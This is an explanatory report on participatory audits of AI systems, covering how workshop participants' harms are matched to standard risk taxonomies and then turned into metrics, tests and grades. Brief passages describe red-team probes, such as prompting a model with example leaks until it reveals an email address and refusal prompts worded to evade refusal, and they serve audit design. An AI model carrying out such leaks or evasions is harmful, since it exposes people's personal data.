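An auditor can start with the taxonomy's relevant categories and add an entry only when a local harm fits none of them. Another option is to keep the local list as the main record and tag each harm with the standard categories it matches. The auditor could also keep two lists, and test for and report the harms on each one separately.

| Design | Comparability between audits | Participants' wording | Workload |
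|---|---|---|---|
| Standard core with local additions | High for the core, low for the additions | Survives only in the additions | Low, since the auditor mainly looks for harms that don't fit |
| Local list with standard tags | Good if auditors tag in the same way, but the list omits categories nobody raised | Survives in every entry | Higher, since somebody has to match every harm |
| Two separate lists | High for the standard list, low for the local one | Survives in the local list | Low at first, but the auditor may later test the same harm twice |

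With a standard core, the harm that SPARRA participants ranked highest would probably go under MIT's "unequal performance across groups". Readers of the audit might learn that scores were less accurate for some patients, but not that participants were worried about late diagnoses. With two separate lists, the auditor might test that inaccuracy twice using different measures. SPARRA could then pass one test and fail the other without anyone noticing that both concerned the same harm.

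A tagged local list avoids both problems. Its main weakness is that it contains only the harms participants raised, so the auditor also has to check the taxonomy for categories with no local entry. With that check, it seems the best default for a participatory audit. A standard core makes more sense when a regulator has prescribed the categories. No published study appears to have compared the three designs in an AI audit, so these recommendations are a judgement and could be wrong.

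Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide for people who link databases, estimates that a careful match takes 10 to 30 minutes, while a quick check of a match suggested by software takes 10 to 100 seconds. For 30 local harms with two matches each, one person would need 10 to 30 hours for careful matching, or less than two hours for quick checks. A small community group could probably manage only the quick checks, unless it limited careful matching to the harms that participants rated most serious.

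### How often a standard form misses a patient's problem

Mental health services face a similar choice when they measure whether therapy is working. They can give every patient the same questionnaire, which lets them compare patients and clinics, or they can ask patients to name and rate their own problems.

Sales, Neves and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing and missing the patient's story through outcome measures*, compared the two approaches in 107 outpatients in Portugal, about half in psychiatric care and half in addiction treatment. The patients first completed PSYCHLOPS, a one-page form on which they wrote down two problems that troubled them and one thing those problems made hard to do. They then completed two standard questionnaires, the 34-question CORE-OM on psychological distress and the nine-question PHQ-9 on depression. Because PSYCHLOPS came first, the standard questions could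 not influence what patients wrote.

The researchers sorted the patients' 279 answers into 51 themes. Two judges compared the themes with the questions on each standard form and rated every match as "definite yes", "possible yes", "possible no" or "definite no", and only a "definite no" counted as a miss.

| Standard form | Share of themes missed | Share of patients with at least one problem missed |
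|---|---|---|
| CORE-OM | 33% | 71% |
| PHQ-9 | 84% | 95% |

The figures for patients include only those who scored high enough on the form in question to suggest a clinical problem. Sales and colleagues cite an earlier study of talking therapy in primary care, which found that CORE-OM missed something for 60% of patients. Many answers in the Portuguese study concerned a patient's circumstances, such as losing a job at the end of a contract or worrying about a relative.

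The 71% is the share of patients for whom CORE-OM missed at least one answer, not the share of answers it missed. If each patient gave three answers and CORE-OM had a one-in-three chance of missing each one, it would miss at least one for about 70% of patients. This estimate is rough because the one-third figure is a share of themes, and some themes were more common than others. Still, it shows how a form can cover most problems and yet miss at least one for most patients. Auditors who report a taxonomy's coverage should therefore give both the share of harms it covers and the share of participants who raised at least one harm it doesn't cover.

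The judges knew what the researchers hoped to find, which may have encouraged them to see gaps, although the strict rule for counting a miss would have limited this. When a patient wrote several problems in one answer, the researchers analysed only the first, so they may have overlooked some misses.

Sales and colleagues could not say whether the missed problems mattered to the measured outcome of therapy. If those problems improve or worsen along with the ones on the standard form, measuring them separately would add little. Auditors face the same uncertainty. If low scores for poorer patients also caused their late diagnoses, a standard test of unequal performance might expose both. But that test would not help a patient who missed out because of a GP's cut-off.

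The comparison with AI audits is loose, because these patients described problems they already had, while workshop participants mostly predict harms. But the study is better evidence than anything available on AI taxonomies. Sales and colleagues doubt that busy clinics could catch the remaining problems by adding standard questionnaires, and recommend a short individual form instead. Similarly, an auditor worried about gaps in one taxonomy may learn more by asking stakeholders than by adding a second taxonomy.

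### From a participant's words to an entry

Health researchers often match free text to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), a standard list of the ways health conditions affect people's lives. In *Mapping information regarding the work-related disability of depression and long-term musculoskeletal pain*, a GP and two physiotherapists did this with doctors' sick-leave certificates. They copied the text word for word, split it into units of meaning and gave each unit the most precise ICF category available. For instance, they split "difficulties walking due to back pain" into walking and back pain.

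An auditor could adapt this procedure as follows:

1. Copy the participant's words exactly and give the entry its own identifier.
2. Split the entry if it contains more than one harm, keeping the full original with each part.
3. State who is hurt, how and when, and ask participants to confirm this version.
4. Compare the harm with the taxonomy's definitions, since titles can mislead, and record every category that matches.
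5. Label each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related.
6. Keep a harm that matches nothing as a full entry, with the same fields as the others.
7. Go through the taxonomy in reverse and list the relevant categories that no local harm matches.
8. Record the taxonomy's name and version, the date and the people who did the matching.

At the third step, the auditor would have to clarify the SPARRA participants' top-ranked harm. The auditor might write that, in the months after the practice receives the score, the GP contacts a patient with low resource access late or not at all because the score understates the patient's risk. The auditor should mark this version as an interpretation until the participants approve it.

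A harm can fail to match for two reasons, and ICF researchers have a code for each. In *Researcher’s Perspective on Musculoskeletal Conditions in Primary Care Physiotherapy Units*, reviewers used "not definable" for a concept that was too vague and "not covered" for one outside the ICF's scope. If a SPARRA participant wrote only "it will make things worse", the auditor would need to ask what they meant. Rewording a clear harm will not make it match if the taxonomy has no category for it.

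If auditors put both kinds in an "other" box, readers are unlikely to look at them. *Mapping the EORTC item library*, which matched a large bank of health questions to the ICF, kept the unmatched concepts and sorted them further. An auditor who did the same over several audits might find that different groups kept raising the same harm missing from the taxonomy, which would be a good reason to propose a new category to its maintainers.

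### What the match labels mean

The five labels come from SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a standard for writing classifications that computers can read. The *SKOS Reference*, from the web standards organisation W3C, defines them for any two concepts in different lists.

| Label | Meaning for a local harm and a standard category |
|---|---|
| Exact | Auditors could use either one in place of the other for almost any purpose |
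| Close | Auditors could swap them for some purposes |
| Broader | The category includes the harm and other things too |
| Narrower | The category covers only part of the harm |
| Related | They are connected, but neither includes the other |

"Broader" and "narrower" are easy to mix up. In SKOS, if a harm has a "broad match" to a category, the category is the broader of the two. Writing "the category is broader" in full avoids the confusion.

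A pair labelled as an exact match cannot also be labelled as a broader, narrower or related match. Only exact matches carry over from one list to the next. If a local harm exactly matches an MIT subdomain, and that subdomain exactly matches an Eticas category, the harm exactly matches the Eticas category too. W3C did not extend this rule to close matches because small differences can add up over several steps. An auditor who has tagged a harm with a close MIT category can use other people's crosswalks to find likely matches in other lists, but has to check each one.

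Mapping Commons advises avoiding "close" where possible, since almost any two similar concepts could qualify. It reserves "related" for direct counterparts of a different kind, such as an apple and an apple tree. A patient's late diagnosis and a model's lack of robustness are also different kinds of thing, so an auditor could use "related" to link them without treating the cause as the harm.

Broader matches will probably be the most common, since participants usually describe particular situations. They also help with comparison, because an auditor can group all the local harms that have a broader match to MIT's privacy subdomain under that heading. This doesn't work for narrower matches, because part of the harm lies outside the category.

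### An example with eight harms and two coders

Only the first harm in the table below comes from the SPARRA workshops. The other seven harms and both coders are invented to illustrate the method. Each coder reads the definitions of MIT's 24 subdomains alone and chooses one main category for each harm, or none. The coders then discuss their choices and agree on the final matches.

| Harm in the participant's words | Coder A | Coder B | Agreed match |
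|---|---|---|---|
| "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses" | Unequal performance | Lack of capability | Unequal performance (broader); lack of capability (related) |
| "It's less accurate for some groups" | Unequal performance | Unequal performance | Unequal performance (close) |
| "Some of us will get worse care because of who we are" | Unfair discrimination | Unfair discrimination | Unfair discrimination (narrower); unequal performance (narrower) |
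| "Someone at work could find out my score" | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy (broader) |
| "The doctor trusted the number and ignored my chest pain" | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance (broader) |
| "Nobody could explain my score, so a mistake in my records stayed there" | Lack of transparency | Loss of agency | Lack of transparency (related) |
| "I scored 39 and the surgery only rang people on 40 or more" | None | None | No match |
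| "Seeing a score of 90 frightened me" | None | None | No match |

Both coders made a reasonable choice for the first harm. Slattery and colleagues define unequal performance as accuracy that depends on group membership and leads to unequal outcomes. A late diagnosis for patients with few resources is one such outcome, so the category is broader than the harm. Coder B focused on the words "inaccurate scores" and chose lack of capability, which covers systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions. That category describes a fault in the system, so the coders kept it as a related match.

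No harm in the table has an exact match. Even "It's less accurate for some groups" is only a close match, because MIT's definition also includes effects such as extra effort and alienation.

Choosing one main category prevents the auditor from counting a harm twice. *Queering the Audits* similarly classifies each harm by its primary mechanism because its four categories can overlap. The other matching categories are still worth recording, since each may suggest a different test.

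The coders chose the same main category for six of the eight harms, or 75%. Some of that agreement could be luck, and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this. The calculation has two steps:

1. Work out how often the coders would agree by chance. For each category, multiply the share of harms that Coder A put there by the share that Coder B put there, then add up the results. "None" contributes 2/8 × 2/8, unequal performance contributes 2/8 × 1/8, and privacy, overreliance and unfair discrimination contribute 1/8 × 1/8 each. The total is 9/64, or 0.14.
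2. Subtract this from the actual agreement, then divide by the most that the coders could have improved on chance. This gives (0.75 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.14) = 0.71.

Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Linking the effect of psoriatic arthritis-related foot involvement* classes values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". But eight harms are too few for a stable result. If Coder B had put the patient's fear of a high score under overreliance, kappa would have fallen to 0.57, which is only moderate. For a list as short as SPARRA's seven harms, the auditor would do better to publish every disagreement alongside the score.

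Larger studies show that good agreement is possible. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harmful effects of AI reported in the news into the 16 second-level categories of AIR 2024. Their agreement was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha. They worked from summaries of each effect, which are probably easier to classify than a participant's own words.

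High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement in one category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, two people labelling responses to AI incidents had an overall kappa of 0.76, but only 0.17 for the subcategory on conflicts of interest. Auditors with enough entries should therefore check agreement for each category, especially before comparing that category's totals with another audit's. They should also check agreement on the match labels separately, because two coders can choose the same category and still disagree about whether the match is broader or close.

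When coders cannot agree, a third person usually decides. In *Linking the patient experience of foot involvement related to psoriatic arthritis*, a third investigator settled disputes, and the team went back to the interview transcripts when needed to check what a patient had meant. They could do this only because they had kept the patients' words. An audit team can also ask the participant.

### Checking in reverse

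Khan and Prithula recommend matching the two lists in both directions. Their example is a school or university where automated decisions leave students with less say over their education. They first match this harm to their standard list, HARM66+, and record how strong each link is. The harm is a direct case of lost control and agency, contributes to manipulation, and may involve algorithmic discrimination under some conditions. They then start from the standard list to look for harms that nobody has named, and find that breach of trust and failures of due process deserve attention.

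For SPARRA, an auditor would need to check only the nine MIT subdomains that remained after the earlier screening. The agreed matches in the example cover six of them. The other three are security, loss of agency and increased inequality. The auditor could go back to participants and ask about these in plain language, for example whether patients should be able to refuse a score, or whether a poorer area could lose services if its scores were too low.

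Participants might respond by adding a harm, or decide that the category doesn't matter to them. The auditor should probably add security regardless, since participants can rarely judge it. The auditor should also record whether each harm came from participants or from the taxonomy. Otherwise, a reader could conclude that patients raised a concern when they only failed to reject it.

Comparing the lists in both directions also produces two coverage figures. In the example, MIT's taxonomy has a category for six of the eight local harms (75%), and the local list has an entry for six of the nine relevant categories (67%). Neither figure accounts for harms missing from both lists. Khan and Prithula overstate their two-way method when they call it "structurally complete", because it can't find those harms either.

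### How Eticas matched its taxonomy to 18 frameworks

Auditors don't have to start every crosswalk from nothing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have matched the Eticas taxonomy by hand to 18 other frameworks, using the SKOS labels. They sort the frameworks into three tiers, because a match to a law has different consequences from a match to a research paper:

| Tier | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
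| Compliance | 7 | EU AI Act; ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Reference | 7 | NIST AI 600-1; OECD principles |
| Academic and vocabulary | 4 | MIT's taxonomy; AIR 2024; IBM's AI Risk Atlas |

Bias, privacy and security each have close or exact matches in at least ten frameworks, while environmental impact has such matches in only four. An auditor can use these figures to see which findings will be easiest to report under other frameworks' headings. An auditor cannot use them to find harms that Eticas has left out, because a missing category has no row in the table.

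Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also worked in reverse, looking in their own taxonomy for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST AI 600-1. They found direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four, and no coverage of intellectual property. The Eticas taxonomy has a subcategory for leaks of confidential or proprietary information, but it doesn't cover copyright or patents. The team reported the gap and told users to find another framework for it, rather than count the subcategory as a weak match, following a rule they call "named gaps over weak matches".

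This rule is just as useful for a local list. Without it, an auditor could force the harm to the patient who scored 39 into "unequal performance across groups" by treating people who score below 40 as a group. The total for that category would then include a harm that no accuracy test could detect.

Eticas labels individual matches less strictly than the rule requires. Its subcategory for unequal outcomes among protected groups has ten matches in eight frameworks, nine labelled close and one broader. One close match is the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues call "distinct and narrower" than the Act's general duty on bias. Another is an ISO control that requires an impact assessment, although they say that harms and activities are different kinds of thing. "Narrower" would be a better label for the first match and "related" for the second, under Mapping Commons'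 definitions.

They also record leaks of personal data as an exact match to MIT's privacy subdomain, although that subdomain covers inferring private information as well. An auditor of SPARRA who relied on this match might test only for leaks.

The same category gives another reason to record a taxonomy's version. Eticas tested for leaks of personal data using version 2.0.0 of its taxonomy. In version 3.0.0, it renamed the subcategory and broadened it to include other confidential information. The old identifier redirects to the new one, so a reader who followed it from an old audit could assume that the auditor had tested for more than they did. Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository's database, released in December 2025, added about 200 risk categories, so a harm that matched no entry before might match one now.

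### IBM's Risk Atlas and software for linked lists

IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a taxonomy with its own cross-references, groups risks by where they originate (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, *AI Risk Atlas*, 2025). The 2025 version has four groups: input, inference (when the model is running), output and non-technical risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists five, replacing input with training data and adding a group for AI agents. Grouping risks by origin can help developers find the part of a system that needs fixing, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that it makes the Atlas harder to match to laws, which are usually organised by the kind of harm.

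Each entry in the Atlas has a description, a reason for concern, a list of related risks in other taxonomies and, where possible, a public example. For hallucination, the related risks are confabulation, from NIST's framework, and overreliance, from a list by OWASP, the software security organisation. Confabulation is nearly the same thing as hallucination, whereas overreliance is something users do in response to false output. The Atlas puts both under "Related Risks" without the SKOS labels that would have shown this difference, so readers have to work it out themselves.

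Risk Atlas Nexus is IBM's free, open-source software for using the Atlas with other taxonomies. According to AI Alliance's *AI Atlas Nexus*, it now goes by that newer name. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes an AI system and chooses one of nine taxonomies, which include MIT's and NIST's.
2. A language model suggests which of the taxonomy's risks apply, and the user reviews them.
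3. For each risk, the software shows the definition, similar risks in other taxonomies, ways to reduce the risk and any relevant benchmarks.

Users can add their own risks. IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* gives a sample entry with four fields for the risk's identifier, name, description and taxonomy. Users then list the risk's matches to other risks in a table, either by hand or with some help from a program that IBM supplies. The table follows SSSOM, a common format for sharing matches between lists. After checking the matches, users run a command that converts the table for the software.

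An auditor could therefore enter the SPARRA harms as a small taxonomy and link each one to MIT's subdomains, creating a local list with standard tags. Anyone who later mapped another taxonomy to MIT's could use those links to find possible matches between it and the SPARRA harms.

However, the software is designed for organisations managing their own AI, and members of the public would struggle to edit its files without technical help. The sample entry has no field for a participant's original words or for who raised the harm. The auditor could put the quotation in the description, but would need to keep the rest of the record elsewhere. The online demonstration is for generative AI, so its suggestions may be less useful for a predictive model like SPARRA.

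A language model could also suggest the matches, which would save a lot of time. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had five models compare ten AI safety documents in pairs and score how similar each pair was on 15 types of activity. The scores varied by model, and the researchers suspect that ambiguous and overlapping categories caused some of the variation. They compared the models' scores with human scores on only two pairs, so the study gives little idea of how accurate the models were.

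A model could reasonably suggest several categories for each harm, with two coders making the final choice. For at least a sample of harms, each coder should choose a category before seeing the model's suggestions, because two people who accept the same suggestion will appear to agree even if it is wrong. The auditor should record which model made the suggestions, as well as the version of the taxonomy.

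## Turning the joined list into tests and verdicts

A taxonomy joined to a local harm list is usually too long to test in full. The auditor has to choose which harms to examine, find a metric for each one (a quantity, computed from the system's behaviour, that stands for the harm) and decide what result would be acceptable. Some standard harms already have a metric and a threshold, but local harms rarely have either, and some local harms need data that nobody has collected.

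### Choosing which harms to test

Most auditors begin by rating each harm's likelihood and impact. Ranking harms by the product of the two ratings can mislead, because on scales from 1 to 5 an unlikely death (impact 5, likelihood 1) ties with a frequent nuisance (impact 1, likelihood 5). Multiplying also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which can be justified for few rating scales. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

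The likelihood of a harm depends partly on how often people use a system in a way that could cause it. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on tests of one kind by the share of real requests that are of that kind. In their figures, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But self-harm made up only 0.05% of requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations, while sexual content made up 5.93%. Multiplying gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 requests overall and one sexual content failure per 110, a difference of roughly 800 times.

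This is a much better estimate of exposure than the test result alone, although real requests may be milder than test prompts. But it would put self-harm near the bottom of an auditor's list, even though one bad response could contribute to a death, so impact needs to stay in a separate column.

Ratings alone may not show which harms to test first. In the SPARRA workshops, only one of the seven harms clearly stood out, and Di Campli San Vito and colleagues concentrated on measuring that one. This was sensible in a two-hour session, but an auditor with time for five tests has to choose four more from a group of near ties. The auditor could ask participants which harms they would test if they could test only three, which forces a choice that ratings do not. Another option is to look for harms that can be tested with the same data. Records of SPARRA scores and later admissions, for example,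 could help test three entries on the joined list: inaccurate scores for patients with few resources, lower accuracy for some groups, and increased inequality between areas.

Some harms should get a test whatever their rating:

- Harms that a law, regulator or contract requires the audit to cover.
- Hidden faults, such as weak security, that participants have little chance of judging.
- Severe harms that nobody can reverse, even if they seem unlikely.
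- Harms to people who had few or no representatives in the workshop.

For SPARRA, these rules would bring in security and probably the GP who trusts a low score despite a patient's chest pain.

Auditors should be wary of dropping a harm because it has no obvious remedy. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the practitioners interviewed did this because they had little time. A developer may gain little from identifying a problem it cannot fix, but an auditor can still recommend restricting or withdrawing the system.

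### From a leaked email address to a grade

Galdon Clavell and colleagues have published one complete example of how Eticas grades a standard harm. The harm is a leak of personal data. The mechanism is disclosure, in which a model reveals personal data from its current input to somebody else. The method has five steps:

1. A probe tries to trigger the mechanism. Here, each probe places an email address in the model's input and tries to make the model reveal it.
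2. The metric is the share of trials in which the address appears in the output.
3. Severity bands, which are ranges of metric values, convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5.
4. The highest severity determines the grade for that subcategory, from A to E. A flag records whether the problem was isolated or widespread.
5. The grades for all the subcategories produce a grade for the whole category, such as privacy. This starts from the worst grade and is adjusted for how many subcategories raise concern.

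The first of the three probes gave the model no example of a leak, and the other two pushed it harder by showing it one or three examples of a model revealing an address.

| Probe | Trials with a leak | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. Eticas also flags the result as "systemic" because two of the three severities are 3 or above. The rates are published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023, so they illustrate the method but don't show how current models perform.

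The three rates average 45%, but the model did not leak the address at that rate under any of the conditions. It protected the address when nobody pushed it and usually failed once somebody showed it what a leak looked like. The average also depends on how many easy probes the auditor includes. Three more probes with no leaks would halve it to 22.5% even though the model had not changed, whereas the highest severity would still be 5. For the same reason, Eticas calculates a separate rate for each type of personal data, so that a low rate for one type does not obscure a high rate for another, such as phone numbers.

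When the highest severity sets the grade, adding probes can make the grade worse but never better, so a thorough auditor will tend to give lower grades than a careless one. If each probe has only a few trials, the highest rate may also be partly bad luck. Two systems' grades are therefore comparable only if the auditors used the same probes and enough trials. Publishing every rate beside the grade would let readers check this, and repeating the worst probe with new trials would show whether its rate stays high.

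The severity bands also vary by mechanism. A model can leak personal data by memorisation, which means reproducing it from its training data. Eticas gives memorisation a severity of 5 from a rate of 30%, but gives disclosure a 5 only from 60%, so a rate of 51% would be a 5 for memorisation and a 4 for disclosure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that people who enter data into a conversation are somewhat aware of the exposure, while people whose details are in the training data are not aware of it at all.

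That makes sense if people enter only their own details. But if a GP receptionist pasted a patient's record into a chatbot, the patient would be just as unaware as someone whose details were in the training data. An auditor of such a system could reasonably use the stricter bands for both mechanisms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe their bands as a first attempt, and accept that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate.

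Stakeholders can therefore have a say in how even a standard harm is tested. The SPARRA participants wanted auditors to be told what counts as effective performance. An auditor could show them the default bands, explain what each would mean for 1,000 patients, and ask whether they would change the boundaries between them.

### Measuring the harm that SPARRA participants ranked first

The participants' main concern was that inaccurate scores for patients with low access to resources could delay diagnoses. No standard metric existed for this harm, so they tried to design one. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that this took considerable time and that participants often struggled to find measures directly related to the harm. The participants mostly preferred simple comparisons. One proposal was that patients with low access to resources should have the same average score as other patients.

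Equal averages would not show that the scores were accurate. The table below uses invented numbers for three groups of 1,000 patients. Every patient scores either 10 or 50, and GPs review only those who score 40 or more.

| | Group A: higher access | Group B: low access, some scores too low | Group C: low access, accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 50 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Emergency admissions among them | 100 | 100 | 50 |
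| Patients who score 10 | 800 | 800 | 900 |
| Emergency admissions among them | 80 | 200 | 90 |
| Average score | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Missed admissions | 80 of 180 (44%) | 200 of 300 (67%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

Groups A and B have the same average score, so the model would pass the participants' test. But a score of 10 should mean a 10% chance of admission, and 25% of the low scorers in group B were admitted. The model would fail the test for group C because its patients have a lower average risk, even though every score in that group is accurate.

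The missed-admission rate is closer to what worried the participants. It is the share of people with an emergency admission whose score was too low to prompt a review. An auditor could calculate it as follows:

1. Take everyone's score on a past date.
2. Use hospital records to find out who had an emergency admission in the next 12 months.
3. Divide these people into groups by their access to resources.
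4. In each group, divide the number who scored below the cut-off by the total number with an admission.
5. Repeat the calculation with other cut-offs, because GPs may not all use the same one.

The rate exposes the problem in group B, but it is almost as high in group C. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor also has to compare predicted and actual admissions among the low scorers. In group B, 10% were predicted to be admitted and 25% were, while in group C both figures are 10%. Better data or a better model could help group B. Neither would do much for group C, whose patients would benefit more from a lower cut-off or from GPs finding them in some other way.

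Real groups will also differ in age and health. Thoma and colleagues found that the size and direction of the differences between groups in SPARRA depended on the metric. They recommend using a wide range of metrics and adjusting for other characteristics, for example by comparing people of similar ages.

Successful care can distort the missed-admission rate too. If GPs kept 50 of group A's high scorers out of hospital, the group's admissions would fall from 180 to 130. The 80 missed admissions would then make up 62% of the total instead of 44%, although no patient would be worse off. An auditor therefore needs to know which patients GPs contacted.

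Even a perfect missed-admission rate would measure only the mechanism behind late diagnosis. To measure the harm itself, the auditor would need dates of diagnosis. The reasons for admission might help, since some emergencies are more likely than others to follow a late diagnosis. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which introduced the fourth version of SPARRA, already breaks down the model's performance by reason for admission.

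The third step is the larger obstacle. Participants wanted to use income or employment to identify patients with low access to resources, but SPARRA's data include neither. The nearest substitute is the Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation. As *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services* explains, the index ranks small areas from most to least deprived, and researchers often divide them into five groups of similar population. An auditor could use existing records to calculate missed admissions for each group.

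However, the index describes areas, so a poor patient in a wealthy area would be placed in the wrong group. Deprivation is also one of SPARRA's inputs, so the model can adjust for differences between areas while still missing differences between neighbours. A good result would therefore be only weak evidence that poorer patients get accurate scores.

A survey could fill the gap if patients agreed to share their income and link it to their health records, but it would have to be large. Fifty patients like those in group B would have about 15 admissions. If the model missed ten of them, the measured miss rate would be 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 85%. With 1,000 patients and 300 admissions, that range would narrow to 61% to 72%. Until someone collects this data, the auditor can report the result for deprived areas as a partial test and list the participants' original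 harm as untested.

### Why a standard category may have no usable test

There are far more public tests for language models than for predictive models like SPARRA, but many are hard to use in an audit. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on language models. They asked about public tests for representational harms, such as stereotyping or demeaning a social group. The practitioners knew of many such tests, but no more than one or two people used any given test.

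The practitioners' most common objections were that the tests did not measure what they claimed to or did not suit the system. One practitioner examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. All 12 practitioners had rejected tests for being too general. For example, a test based on casual conversation may miss stereotypes that would appear in a workplace assistant.

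Other tests produced a number that nobody could interpret. One practitioner asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Half the practitioners were uncomfortable using public datasets, because a model may have seen the test questions during training, and a good score would then mean little. Security rules, data licences and lack of time ruled out some potentially useful tests.

These interviews show why tests go unused, but not how often. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and interviewed only one of them. They suspect their sample overrepresents people who had difficulties. Those interviewed did say they had similar problems with tests for other contested concepts, such as disinformation.

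Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define a harm precisely before they measure it, publish typical results for comparison, and make tests easy to adapt. But if each auditor adapts a test differently, their results under the same heading may no longer be comparable. Stakeholders can help define a harm. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) used stakeholders' views to suggest improvements to a definition of erasure, the harm of treating a group as if it did not exist.

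Leading benchmarks have left some categories untested. *AIR-Bench 2024* compared three of these benchmarks with the 45 categories that AIR 2024 draws from laws and company policies. HarmBench covered 12 categories (26%), HEx-PHI 23 (51%) and SALAD-Bench 32 (71%). All three omitted categories including automated decision-making, discrimination against protected groups, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices and discouraging people from voting or taking part in politics.

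AIR-Bench was designed to fill these gaps. It has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of AIR 2024's 314 specific risks. Each prompt asks a model to do something risky, and some use an unusual dialect or cite an authority to make refusal less likely. A second model, GPT-4o, scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for help. GPT-4o has separate instructions for each category, and its scores agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.69 reported for a method that used the same instructions for every category). The main result is the share of prompts the tested model refuses.

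Refusal is a reasonable metric for a request to write malware, but it works poorly for some other categories. To test automated decision-making, AIR-Bench gives a model a fictional person's finances and asks whether they should get a loan. A model scores well by refusing, but the test cannot show whether a lender's own system treats applicants fairly. The test is no use for SPARRA, which never receives a request it could refuse. A chatbot that refused every medical question would get a perfect score for medical advice without helping anyone. The AIR-Bench paper acknowledges that complete refusal may not be ideal.

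A broad category's overall result can also hide weak spots. Most models refused to write hate speech about age, but many were much more likely to write it about occupation. An auditor should therefore check the specific risks that matter to the system's users as well as the overall result.

The imbalance persists in more recent benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks they examined tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, while just two looked for wholly unforeseen risks. They describe tool use and reasoning over several steps as largely unexplored. About 79% of the benchmarks mainly reported pass or fail rates, so a trivial failure could count as much as a dangerous one.

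### Testing local categories with a written policy

Public benchmarks are unlikely to include a harm that one workshop has just named. If the system produces text, an auditor can instead write a definition of the harm and give it to a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. Older safety classifiers have fixed categories, but newer ones can follow a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write such a policy for one of these models, with custom categories, definitions and thresholds.

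Suppose Public Health Scotland added a chatbot to explain SPARRA scores. One invented local harm in the earlier example was a patient's fear on seeing a score of 90. The auditor and participants could write a policy to flag any explanation that presents a high score as a certainty or omits what the patient can do next. The classifier could then check thousands of the chatbot's answers.

The usual measure of accuracy is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the classifier catches). A perfect classifier scores 1. Three papers from the past few months report results for policies that the models had to follow as written. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests the small classifier Shieldstral and several others on categories that differ from Shieldstral's training categories. *Nemotron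 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) uses two existing benchmarks of custom policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) applies the rules of the social network Bluesky to real posts that the team labelled by hand.

| Source | Material | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calvi and colleagues | Artificial pairs of similar texts | 0.94 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b; 0.91 for Shieldstral |
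| Singh and colleagues | Two benchmarks of custom policies | 0.85 for Nemotron 3.5 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Posts that Bluesky had already moderated | 0.92 for the best models |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Random posts | 0.60 for the best model, Gemini 3.5; 0.13 for Shieldstral |

The large drop on random posts is the most important result for an auditor. Only 2.7% of those posts broke the rules, so even a low false alarm rate produced many false alarms relative to real violations. Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. In 1,000 posts with 27 violations, it would catch about 18, miss nine and wrongly flag about 15 other posts. Shieldstral flagged about a third of the random posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. Harmful answers from a chatbot may be just as rare, so a high score on a balanced test is weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform in an audit.

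A classifier trained on a specific policy can do better. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) limited each model to flagging at most 5% of safe items. Their trained classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the best of the other models caught about 66% of each. They developed both the classifier and the test, which probably favours the classifier. The classifier's 14 categories are also fixed. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform its own models. A community group is unlikely to have that many examples of a harm it has just identified, so a written policy is usually the only practical choice.

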